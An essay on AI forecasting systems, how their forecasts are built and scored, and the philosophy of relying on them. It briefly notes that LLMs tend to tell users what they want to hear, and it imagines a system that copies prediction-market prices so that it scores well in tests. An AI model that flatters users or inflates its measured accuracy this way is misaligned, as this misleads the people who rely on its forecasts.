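# Relying on AI forecasts: epistemic dependence and when it becomes unhealthy

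## AI forecasts and how they are scored

An AI forecast is an AI system's probability or estimate for a future event, such as a 62% chance that a party wins an election or a range for the price of oil at the end of the year. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with extra software that guides the model through research. They do what forecasters call judgmental forecasting, which draws on news reports, documents and past experience as well as the tables of numbers that statistical models use. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. A statistical model can produce a decent estimate from similar properties and market trends. But if a news article claims that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting, anyone can see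 that this is bad for the price, yet it is hard to include this information in the model.

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts, who turned out to be barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later found a small group with real skill and called them superforecasters, a name that now covers people with a proven record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The other established source of probabilities is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and markets cover only a small number of questions of general interest (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). An AI forecast takes minutes, costs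 a few dollars and is available for nearly any question that someone can state precisely.

People who would never have hired a superforecaster can now get a probability for almost anything, and few of them will redo the research behind it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on grounds that someone or something else has but the believer does not. It is common and often harmless. Whether it remains harmless with AI forecasts depends on how good the forecasts are and what people do with them.

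### One forecast from start to finish

In 2026 some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes using a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate the project's chances. Forecasters need a question with a definite answer, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of such infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. Two minutes in, the system had launched three subagents (separate runs of the model, each with its own research task), had gone through 16 websites and was looking into whether a certain air-cleaning technology could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes it returned an answer of 7%, with a written rationale and 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

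The rationale listed several conditions that would all have to hold. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines had failed. Infections with rhinoviruses, a large family of cold viruses, had fallen only modestly during the COVID lockdowns and then rebounded quickly. The project itself expected to have products on the market in five to seven years or later, on a budget under $500 million, and people might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. The US also does not routinely count colds nationwide, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate.

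That last reason is about measurement, not health. The 7% is the chance that the question, as worded, resolves to "yes", and a reader who cares only about how many people will be sneezing in 2040 should probably use a slightly higher number. Readers who remember only the number can easily miss this kind of gap between the question asked and the one they care about.

Alexander then tried a rival system from the company Preseen, which returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the ambiguous wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same published material and repeated its mistakes, and nobody can score the forecasts before 2040. Even then, the outcome will settle very little. If colds do halve, the 7% forecast could still have been sound, since events with that probability happen about one time in fourteen.

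### How a system gets to its number

FutureSearch keeps how its system works private, but other builders have described theirs, and those designs are similar. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes one of the best documented, from the company Cassi. An LLM first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For the colds question, these might cover how far infections fell during lockdowns or how long a new vaccine takes to win approval. The software then fetches current pages and discards outdated or irrelevant material.

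This research stage matters because an LLM's own knowledge stops at some date during its training. Alur and colleagues, who built their forecaster at the hedge fund Bridgewater, found that searching helps most when the model chooses each query based on what the previous ones found. A handful of queries fixed in advance helped less, and with the weaker of two search services they hardly helped at all. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, each forecast involves dozens of searches and dozens of pages and costs about a dollar.

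Next the system makes several forecasts of the same event, because single runs are unstable. One run misses a key article, another uses the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind usually happen), and a third is an outlier only because LLMs produce text with some randomness. xAI's entry to the same competition as Cassi's simply gave its model some search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system for predicting whether company mergers will go through. Its model starts from historical completion rates, adjusts for the details of the deal, and does this five times; the median is the answer. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning bots in one autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts.

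More complex ways of combining forecasts can reduce accuracy. When Alur and colleagues had an LLM weigh all the forecasts and settle on a figure, it was substantially less accurate than a simple average because it gave outliers too much weight. They had more success with a supervising model that looked for points on which the forecasts disagreed and ran new searches to resolve them. *LEAP* (2026) has the LLM interpret each piece of evidence separately and leaves the combining to an explicit probability formula. An outsider can audit this method more easily than free-form reasoning.

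Many systems then apply a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that LLMs hedge, for example by forecasting 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They suspect this comes from the stage of training that uses human ratings of a model's answers. Their fix, Platt scaling, stretches forecasts away from 50%. A simple version squares the odds. A 60% forecast has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A 90% forecast becomes nearly 99%, and a 50% forecast does not change. Builders disagree about whether this correction is still necessary. Cassi leaves it out on the grounds that current LLMs are already broadly well calibrated, while *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a clear gain from it for bots. Both could be right, because a correction that helps bots on average may not help the best ones.

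Two optional steps affect how independent a forecast is. For questions that also trade on a prediction platform, Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and lets an LLM revise the forecast if the two are far apart. This improves accuracy, but a user who then checks the forecast against the market is partly checking the market against itself. FutureSearch's *Forecast* describes a final pass that reconciles each answer with patterns from thousands of earlier forecasts. The pass keeps answers to repeated questions stable, and users can switch it off when they need forecasts that are independent of each other.

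### The Brier score, calibration and resolution

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so forecasters are usually scored over many questions. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² across all the questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Alexander's 7% will score 0.005 if colds do not halve and 0.865 if they do.

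Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is t, a forecast of p has an expected score of t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p², which equals t(1 − t) + (p − t)². Lower scores are better. The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals t, so the way to get the best expected score is to state one's honest best estimate. Statisticians call a measure with this property strictly proper. It also penalizes hedging: forecasting 60% for an event whose true chance is 85% raises the expected score from 0.1275 to 0.19.

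A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will occur. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. To see why both matter, take a large set of events in which half have a 10% chance of happening and half have a 50% chance, so that 30% happen overall.

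| Forecaster | Forecast where 10% happen | Forecast where 50% happen | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Separates the halves, calibrated | 10% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Separates the halves, overconfident | 0% | 80% | 0.22 |

The forecaster who always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts can't help distinguish one event from another. Forecasting 10% for one half of the events and 50% for the other, to match how often each half occurs, improves the Brier score by 0.04 (lower is better). This improvement is the resolution, the average squared distance between the frequency in each half and the overall 30%. The overconfident forecaster separates the events just as well, but the mismatch between forecasts and frequencies adds 0.05 to the score, making it worse than always forecasting the base rate. In general, the Brier score equals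 the spread in the outcomes (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), minus resolution, plus calibration error.

Serious forecasters' scores differ only slightly on this scale. In Alur and colleagues' tests, good searching improved the score from 0.123 with no searching to 0.114. FutureSearch considers a lasting edge of 0.01 substantial, often enough to change a decision from buying to selling.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between probabilities close to 0% or close to 100%. If an event's true chance is 0.3%, a forecast of 3% overstates the danger tenfold but worsens the expected score by less than 0.001. This hardly matters for a question about who wins an election, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster. A good average score is weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 0.3% risk from a 3% one. FutureSearch currently lists 3% and 97% as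 the limits of its yes-or-no answers, so a 3% forecast from it may represent a much smaller probability.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means letting a forecast shape one's belief or decision. Trust is the attitude of expecting the source to be right or to take responsibility. The two usually go together, but an analyst with a deadline may put an AI forecast they strongly doubt into a report because nothing better is available.

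Alexander gives an example of the opposite. He thinks highly of AI forecasters and expects other people to be too stubborn about them. He asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his own movement had invested heavily, and got 1% and 2.2%. He admits to an "uh oh" moment, but then decided that the question was outside what such systems are good at, and kept his hopes.

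Appropriate reliance means giving a forecast the weight that its accuracy and one's own information warrant. Overreliance is giving it more weight than that, and underreliance is giving it less. Suppose someone starts at 40% on some question, sees an AI forecast of 10%, and should end up at 15%, given the system's record and their own knowledge. Moving only to 35% would be underreliance. Going all the way to 10% would be mild overreliance, even if the event then failed to happen, because the test is what the evidence supported when the person made up their mind. Whether Alexander was wrong to discount the AI forecasts depends on the same test. He argued that AI specialists have in the past beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, but he also concedes that it is "a bad look" to reject the machines the first time they challenge his worldview. A good reason for discounting a forecast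 can also be a convenient one, which makes it hard to notice one's own underreliance.

How much weight to give AI forecasts has become a pressing question because the best systems now roughly match top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In the latest tournament results, ten professionals led the ten best bots by a margin well within the range of chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Traders on prediction markets use AI forecasts, as do hedge funds such as Balyasny, which uses AI to forecast merger deals (Robinson, 2026, *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*). Top human forecasters also use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis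 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

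## How relying on an AI forecast differs from relying on a person, an instrument or a market

Most people who accept the 7% forecast about the common cold will not have read the 212 sources behind it, and many would not know how to weigh them if they had. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to rely on human experts in this way, and philosophers still use his argument when they ask whether anyone should defer to an AI system.

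### Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to get it for all of them. So either much of what people believe is irrational, or a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it.

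Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim, and a layperson has none but has good reason to believe that the expert did the work needed to get it. Hardwig thinks the layperson then has good reason to believe the claim, even if they could never do that work or understand the evidence. Anyone who rejects this has to accept the odd conclusion that people become less rational as their culture's knowledge grows, since each of them can check a smaller share of it.

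Hardwig makes the more controversial claim that laypeople who try to escape their dependence on experts by reading up on the subject and forming their own opinion usually make things worse, because they replace a well-tested belief with a crude one. Laypeople can raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether the objections are any good, and a layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still looks right. Asking other experts about the first one is sensible, but it only extends the dependence. Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer if there is reason to think that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. When the experts disagree and nobody can rank them, he thinks the layperson should suspend judgment if possible.

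Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that if anyone knows the result, it may be the group rather than any individual member.

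If an AI system takes the expert's place in this argument, the user still needs good reason to think its forecast is well founded. Hardwig identifies experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, and he expects them to be right more often than laypeople when such inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. In forecasting it often isn't. The political experts Tetlock studied had spent their careers on their subjects, yet they barely beat chance. Reading 212 sources is therefore weak evidence that a system's forecast is good. Users need evidence that this kind of research leads to accurate forecasts, which in practice means a record of scored forecasts.

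Hardwig also argued that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when one more person hears that the expert has evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and counts the layperson's good reason to believe the expert as evidence. The objection seems right for forecasts, because someone who learns that an accurate forecaster puts an event at 7% should usually adjust their own probability, as they would for other evidence. But Hardwig's point is still useful when counting evidence, since five colleagues who quote the same AI forecast have only one piece of evidence between them.

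### Is an AI forecast testimony?

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for forming beliefs from what others say, and they disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces one answer, reductionism, to David Hume. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. "Global" reductionists look for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Such reasons are little help with an AI forecast, because evidence that people are honest about everyday matters is no reason to trust a program's forecast of oil prices.

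"Local" reductionists ask for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, which suits AI forecasts much better. A user could request fifty forecasts on questions that resolve within a month, score them, and have a reason for trust that depends very little on anyone's word. Few users will do this, and most will instead read that a research institute ranked the system highly, which is testimony from people. Critics of reductionism often complain that hardly anyone has done enough first-hand checking to satisfy it, and the same is true of most people who use AI forecasts.

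Anti-reductionists, who follow the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid, think that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. If a stranger in a foreign city tells you that your hotel is three blocks down the road, you seem justified in believing it, even though you know nothing about the stranger. Reid's explanation was that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe each other, with some sense of when not to. In reply, critics imagine that aliens drop a notebook on the street. It is written in what looks like English and contains a report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it still seems irrational.

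An AI forecast from an unfamiliar system is closer to the notebook than to the stranger. LLMs learn from human writing, so they may pick up some of the human tendency to tell the truth, but a user can't take that for granted. Trusting forecasts by default is a poor policy whoever makes them. The stranger knows where the hotel is from living nearby, but if they tell you who will win the next election, their honesty hardly matters, because most honest people are not good at forecasting elections.

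On the assurance view, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Richard Moran and Benjamin McMyler argue that this can give the listener a right to complain if the claim turns out to be false. Software can't take responsibility in this sense. But the view needs adjusting even for human forecasters. If a superforecaster gives a 7% chance that colds will halve, and they do, that alone doesn't give you grounds for complaint. You could complain if the forecaster had skipped the research or changed the number to please a client. A forecaster can therefore vouch for the quality of the work, and a company can do something similar for its AI system, for example by guaranteeing that it published all its test results. This assurance comes from people, and it usually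 covers the system as a whole rather than the particular forecast a user is reading.

Some philosophers combine these views. In one version, the speaker must in fact be reliable, and the listener must have enough independent reason to trust the speaker that doing so isn't irrational. This view probably fits AI forecasts best. It doesn't require users to verify everything themselves, and it explains why two equally careful users can differ in how justified they are when one happens to pick a reliable system and the other picks an unreliable one with a similar website.

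### Forecasts as instrument readings

One could also treat an AI forecast like a thermometer reading. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls a belief instrument-based if someone forms it by relying on an instrument's read-out. Ernest Sosa thinks that testimony also depends on instruments, because people can access each other's minds only through media such as language. On his account, people may trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they get by using it repeatedly and finding that it is right.

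A fuel gauge is a sensible but limited comparison for thinking about trust in AI forecasters. The fuel in the tank causes the gauge's reading, but nothing that happens in 2040 can cause a forecast made in 2026. A barometer is a better comparison. It measures the current air pressure, and a person who sees the pressure falling infers that a storm is coming. That person can trust the measurement and still question the inference. An AI forecaster both gathers the facts and draws the inference, so a user who sees only the final number can't judge them separately. Separate runs of an AI forecaster can also differ, while a working barometer gives much the same reading twice in a row.

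Other philosophers want a category between instruments and speakers. Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack, so Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed the term "quasi-testimony" in 2020. Freiman later suggested "AI-testimony" in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024). For Freiman, an output counts as AI-testimony if its content is a proposition, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and the recipient experiences it much like a human's statement. Weng Hong, in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), accepts testimony from AI but considers the "quasi" category unnecessary.

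In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help much. In one example, a student gets essays from several LLMs and hands in the best one, and the professor recognizes the fraud but still learns something from the essay. Because a human chose the essay, it may fall outside Freiman's definition. An AI forecast may also fall outside it once an analyst pastes the forecast into a report, and perhaps signs the report, even though this makes the forecast no more or less accurate.

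Bell's alternative is to reason about an AI system as if it were a human speaker, and to check each time whether a difference between the two would invalidate the conclusion. His main illustration is Amber Ross's adaptation of Hardwig. Ross argues that people should defer to an opaque AI system, meaning one whose workings they can't follow, only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, transparent models could not practically do it, and nobody can explain the AI satisfactorily in the time available. These conditions would rule out some uses of AI forecasters. If a simple formula based on past completion rates can predict well enough whether mergers will be completed, there is no need to defer to an LLM whose reasoning is harder to inspect.

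Bell is less convincing on how to choose between two AI systems that disagree. He thinks the same clues apply as with two human experts, such as their records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, and he sees no difference between humans and AI that would change this. But agreement among AI systems may be weaker evidence, because systems that learned from much the same text can share the same mistake. Human experts share textbooks too, so the difference is one of degree, but it could be large.

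### Koskinen's argument about accountability

Inkeri Koskinen (2023) thinks that science, at least, needs people who answer for its results. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* builds on Hardwig's point that no member of a large research team can check everyone else's work, so they have to trust each other. This trust means more than expecting good results, because a colleague who invents data has betrayed the team, not just disappointed it as a stopped clock disappoints its owner. Scientists keep this trust reasonable through training, peer review and records that others could check if necessary.

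Ordinary instruments fit this account even when the scientists who use them don't understand them, because somebody else does and can take responsibility for them. Goldberg points out that an instrument is the product of a lot of intellectual work by people. Koskinen writes that when we cross a bridge, we are trusting the engineers and builders.

Many AI systems are different because even their developers don't fully understand them. Koskinen borrows a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know everything relevant about it. She gives the example of a small, colorful patch that researchers designed to make image classifiers detect a toaster, which worked wherever they put it in a scene. Scientists would probably notice if a seagull was labeled a toaster, but they could easily miss a subtler error. They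 now depend on such systems much as they depend on colleagues, except that nobody can take informed responsibility for what the systems do.

Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a scan and cite a good record, but can't be certain that nothing else influenced the diagnosis. Peters argues that if this is enough for us to trust the neuroradiologist, we should also trust an AI system with a similar record and similar explanations. Koskinen answers that scientists can give others everything they need to evaluate a conclusion, whatever went on in their heads, but explanations that software produces after the fact do not. Peters disagrees because developers can test such explanations, for instance by hiding a feature that supposedly mattered and seeing whether the system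 does worse. He also thinks that trust comes in degrees, and that developers who choose the training data and monitor the results have more responsibility than Koskinen allows.

*Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. It argues that scientists can rely on the system without trusting anyone to understand everything it has learned, as long as trustworthy researchers have tested it and established that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, likewise argues that good inductive evidence can justify trusting unexplainable AI. Duede (2022), however, argues that past reliability alone can't justify relying on a deep learning model, even if the model did well on data it had not seen before.

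The AlphaFold2 reply shifts responsibility from the people who build a system to the people who test it, which seems right for forecasting. A superforecaster probably couldn't explain why they said 7% and not 9%, and their clients don't mind as long as someone honest has scored their past forecasts. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about computed results in general, which is that responsibly judging their reliability typically takes an institution that divides up the work when the results are meant to guide action. But forecasts are harder to test than protein shapes, because a laboratory can measure a protein that already exists. Tests of a forecaster always use past questions, and the world may have changed by the time of the next one, so Duede's doubts apply more strongly to forecasting.

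In one respect an AI forecaster is easier to examine than a person, because it can forecast again without an article it used before, while a human expert can't forget one on request. Anyone who controls what the system reads can therefore apply a version of Peters's test. For example, they could remove the articles about colds rebounding after the COVID lockdowns and run the forecast again several times. If the answer stays at 7%, the rebound probably mattered less to the forecast than the written rationale suggested.

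Koskinen does not object to opaque AI when scientists use it only to find hypotheses, which they then justify in some other way. By the same standard, it is fine to use an AI forecast to find arguments and then check them oneself. Her worry applies when people rely on the number itself, which is usually what they want from a forecast.

### Five sources compared

The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions to most of the entries.

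| Source | Who is accountable | Visible reasons | Stake in being right | Independence from other sources | How soon errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | The expert, by name | Yes, and the expert can answer questions | Reputation, sometimes a license | Partial: own experience, but shared training | From days (a car repair) to decades |
| Thermometer | The maker | None, but the mechanism is well understood | None, though the maker wants sales | High: it responds to the temperature itself | Minutes, with a second thermometer |
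| Search engine | Publishers for their pages, the company for the ranking | The pages themselves | Advertising income, loosely tied to accuracy | Low: it finds what others have written | Often at once, by comparing pages |
| Prediction market | Nobody for the price; the exchange for its rules | None | Traders' own money | Partial: traders read the same news, and some use AI forecasts | When the question resolves, over many questions |
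| AI forecaster | The company, usually for the system and not for each forecast | A written rationale, which may not match what produced the number | None for the software; sales and reputation for the company | Partial: mostly published material, sometimes market prices | When the question resolves, over many questions |

Nobody answers for a prediction market's price, and the price comes with no explanation. People rely on it anyway because traders lose money when they are wrong, and anyone who thinks the price is off can profit by correcting it. An AI forecaster gives plenty of reasons but loses nothing when it is wrong. The company behind it wants accurate forecasts, but it also wants satisfied customers, and LLMs have a known tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Hardwig's exception for experts with an interest in the outcome is therefore still useful, although the interest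 is the company's.

Independence is harder to judge. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that a chatbot's answer is evidence of what many people say on a topic, which is useful if those people are diverse and coherent. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that LLMs reliably pass on information whose basis humans have already established. That description fits an answer about the boiling point of water, but only part of a forecast. The facts about cold viruses came from published sources, while the 7% was the system's own estimate. A user who has already read the same sources learns little from the facts and can't trace the estimate to a person who worked it out.

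### What is special about forecasts

In one of Hardwig's examples, a service station attendant checks the oil in his car and tells him it is fine. If Hardwig had doubts, he could look at the dipstick himself. Even when a claim is far beyond a layperson, some expert can usually check it. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 this way yet, because the outcome hasn't happened. A careful user can still expose a bad forecast by verifying the facts in the rationale, reading the exact wording of the question and testing whether related forecasts are consistent, though passing these checks doesn't show that a forecast is good. For example, if a halving of colds by 2035 would also count for 2040, a system that gives the earlier date a higher chance has made a mistake.

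Waiting for the outcome may do little to help a user choose between two forecasters. An outcome favors one over the other by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. FutureSearch's AI forecast gave a 7% chance that colds would halve, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. If colds do halve, this favors Preseen by 8.8 to 7, or about 1.26 to 1. If they don't, it favors FutureSearch by 93 to 91.2, or about 1.02 to 1. Either result would be almost no help in choosing between them, even after a wait of fourteen years. If one forecaster had said 30% and the other 60%, the outcome would still favor one of them by at most 2 to 1. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which FutureSearch's system never gives.

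Human forecasters are also hard to hold accountable, because a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. A colleague can point out that a doctor misread a scan, but a pundit who gave the losing candidate a 70% chance can say that the other 30% came up, and may well be right. The gap in accountability between people and AI is therefore smaller in forecasting than in Koskinen's laboratories. To hold either to account, someone has to collect many forecasts before the outcomes are known and score them all. This is easier with AI, which can answer hundreds of questions in a day and can't refuse to take part, but it works only if someone other than the seller chooses the questions and scores the answers.

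## What separates healthy from unhealthy dependence

Relying on other people's knowledge is normal, and refusing a better forecast makes your own judgments less accurate. If the right estimate for some event, given everything you know, is 15% and you insist on 40%, you worsen your Brier score by 0.0625 on average, more than six times the 0.01 advantage that FutureSearch considers substantial. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model, on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts of a storm's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system. An emergency manager who refused to use the AI model because nobody fully understands it would be planning evacuations with less accurate forecasts.

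Dependence can be deep without being unhealthy, and it differs from overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for errors of judgment on particular occasions and "overdependence" for a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. Someone could give every forecast the right weight this year but misjudge the forecasts next year because the company changed the model and they didn't notice. Whether dependence is healthy is therefore partly determined by what would happen if something went wrong.

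Ibrahim and colleagues also propose counting reliance on an AI system as overreliance when the person doesn't get the outcome they wanted. That doesn't work for forecasts, because someone can rely on a sound 10% forecast of rain, leave their umbrella at home and still get wet.

### Five tests and their counterexamples

If dependence on AI forecasts is healthy, people should rely on them less when they become less accurate. People whose reliance wouldn't change are probably following a habit or a brand. But users can't easily judge accuracy from the outcomes they see. When a forecaster gives something a 10% chance and it happens, a very responsive user may drop the forecaster for no good reason, and Ibrahim and colleagues list distrust after past errors as one cause of underreliance. Users also don't have to track accuracy themselves. Most people have never looked up their weather app's record,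 and they do fine because meteorologists track it for them. It therefore seems better to ask whether anyone is tracking the forecasts' accuracy and could warn users if it fell.

Another test is whether you can check the forecast against an independent source. This can expose an error before the outcome is known, which is especially valuable for a forecast for a distant year such as 2040. Disagreement is a reason to look again, but it doesn't show which source is wrong, because a forecaster that disagrees with all the others is sometimes right. In early October 2026, conventional models initially showed Hurricane Isaias heading toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. One storm is weak evidence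 about a model, but anyone who had trusted the AI only when other models agreed with it would have lost its main advantage.

Whether you could manage without the forecasts matters less than how bad losing them would be and whether another supplier could step in. Suppliers can go bankrupt or raise their prices, and a customer who can't leave has little power to complain. But many people with diabetes could not manage without a glucose meter, and nobody thinks they should practice doing without one. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a similar argument that losing some speed at mental arithmetic is not very worrying, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about LLMs, because people use them for all kinds of reasoning and judgment, and they are not yet reliable across that whole range. Forecasting seems to lie somewhere in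 between. Estimating whether a merger will close is a narrow skill, but working out which evidence matters is useful almost everywhere.

Dependence is also healthier when someone has shown the system to be reliable in the domain where you are using it. A good record on elections is little evidence of reliability on epidemics. Applied strictly, this test rules out forecasts of new kinds of events, which are often the ones people need most. At the start of 2020 hardly any forecaster had a record on global pandemics, and refusing to forecast would not have helped anyone prepare. It makes more sense to give a forecast outside the proven domain less weight than to ignore it. That still requires knowing where the domain ends, which can be surprisingly hard with AI systems.

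Healthy dependence plausibly requires users to know what a forecast covers, how accurate similar forecasts have been and what it leaves out, even if nobody can tell them how the system arrived at the number. A mayor who closes the schools because of a 30% chance, for example, needs to know what the 30% refers to, and will have to defend the decision to parents. The most demanding test, whether users understand enough to act on the forecast and answer for the decision, is less plausible because of how hurricane forecasters use AI. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why the AI gets the right answer makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". But they would find it hard to explain to people in the path of a storm that they had ignored their best model for this reason.

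### Is accuracy enough?

Reliabilist philosophers would judge dependence almost entirely by accuracy. Alvin Goldman argued in the 1970s that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For probabilities, the standard has to be something like accuracy over many questions. On this view, reliance is healthy as long as the source is accurate, and the tests above matter only because they help people keep relying on accurate sources. If people who don't understand a subject get better forecasts from a machine than experts get from their own understanding, then insisting on understanding makes everyone's beliefs less accurate.

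Duncan Pritchard discusses a well-known case against this view in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012). A man called Temp reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever he looks, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true, but not because of his own ability, so Pritchard concludes that he doesn't know the temperature. Even if Temp is doing fine while the helper stays, as a reliabilist might reply, he has no way to notice if the helper leaves.

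Something similar could happen with an AI system that does poor research and then replaces its answer with the price on a prediction market whenever there is one. It would score well in any test that used questions from prediction markets. A user who saw those scores and then trusted its forecast about the common cold in 2040, where there is no market to copy, would be making Temp's mistake. The reliabilist can say that this reliance was never well placed. That seems right, but it means that well-placed reliance requires some knowledge of why the forecasts have been accurate, or at least of where they stop being accurate.

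Pritchard also thinks that understanding is worth having for its own sake. If a fire officer tells a child that faulty wiring burned down the house, the child may know why the house burned down without understanding how faulty wiring could cause a fire. Someone who has only the 7% forecast for the common cold is in much the same position. Unlike someone who has followed the reasoning, they would have to ask the system again to find out how the number should change if a nasal spray turned out to be popular.

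J. Adam Carter argues in *Intellectual Autonomy, Epistemic Dependence and Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) that autonomous thinkers rely on other people and on technology to an appropriate extent while continuing to direct their own thinking. On this view, a person who decides which questions are worth asking and can say why they trust a given forecaster loses no autonomy by accepting its numbers. This ideal is sensible but more demanding than it looks, because a company that sends its customers a daily list of forecasts has already decided for them which questions are worth asking, even if every number on the list is excellent.

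How much autonomy matters probably depends on the question. Few people want to understand why it will rain tomorrow, but most would want to understand the reasons for a forecast that makes them change careers. Following the reliabilist's advice has no downside for the rain forecast, but for the career forecast it leaves out something the person cares about.

A different approach judges dependence by its effects on society. Each user's reliance may be reasonable while the total is dangerous. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many organizations in a critical sector may buy the same AI system, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that people could come to trust early, imperfect tools so much that better ones struggle to replace them. People also use their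 current tools to judge new ones, so the better their current tools are, the more easily they can recognize further improvements. Forethought doesn't object to dependence itself, and in its hopeful scenario decision-makers can get forecasts as good as a superforecaster's whenever they want them.

There is little evidence yet on whether dependence on AI will turn out to be healthy or unhealthy. Forethought offers historical parallels for both outcomes, such as the Scientific Revolution for the healthy one and cults for the unhealthy one. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs sort 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of them between 2015 and 2025. But their definition covers any case in which people relied on AI without adequate checking, and a database of incidents can't show how often relying on AI went well.

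The social view is also a little awkward as advice to an individual. A farmer can't do much about every other farmer reading the same rain forecast, and it would be silly to choose a less accurate one for the sake of diversity. The view makes more sense as a standard for governments and for the companies that sell forecasts, since they can pay for alternatives and publish scores.

### How public weather forecasting does on the tests

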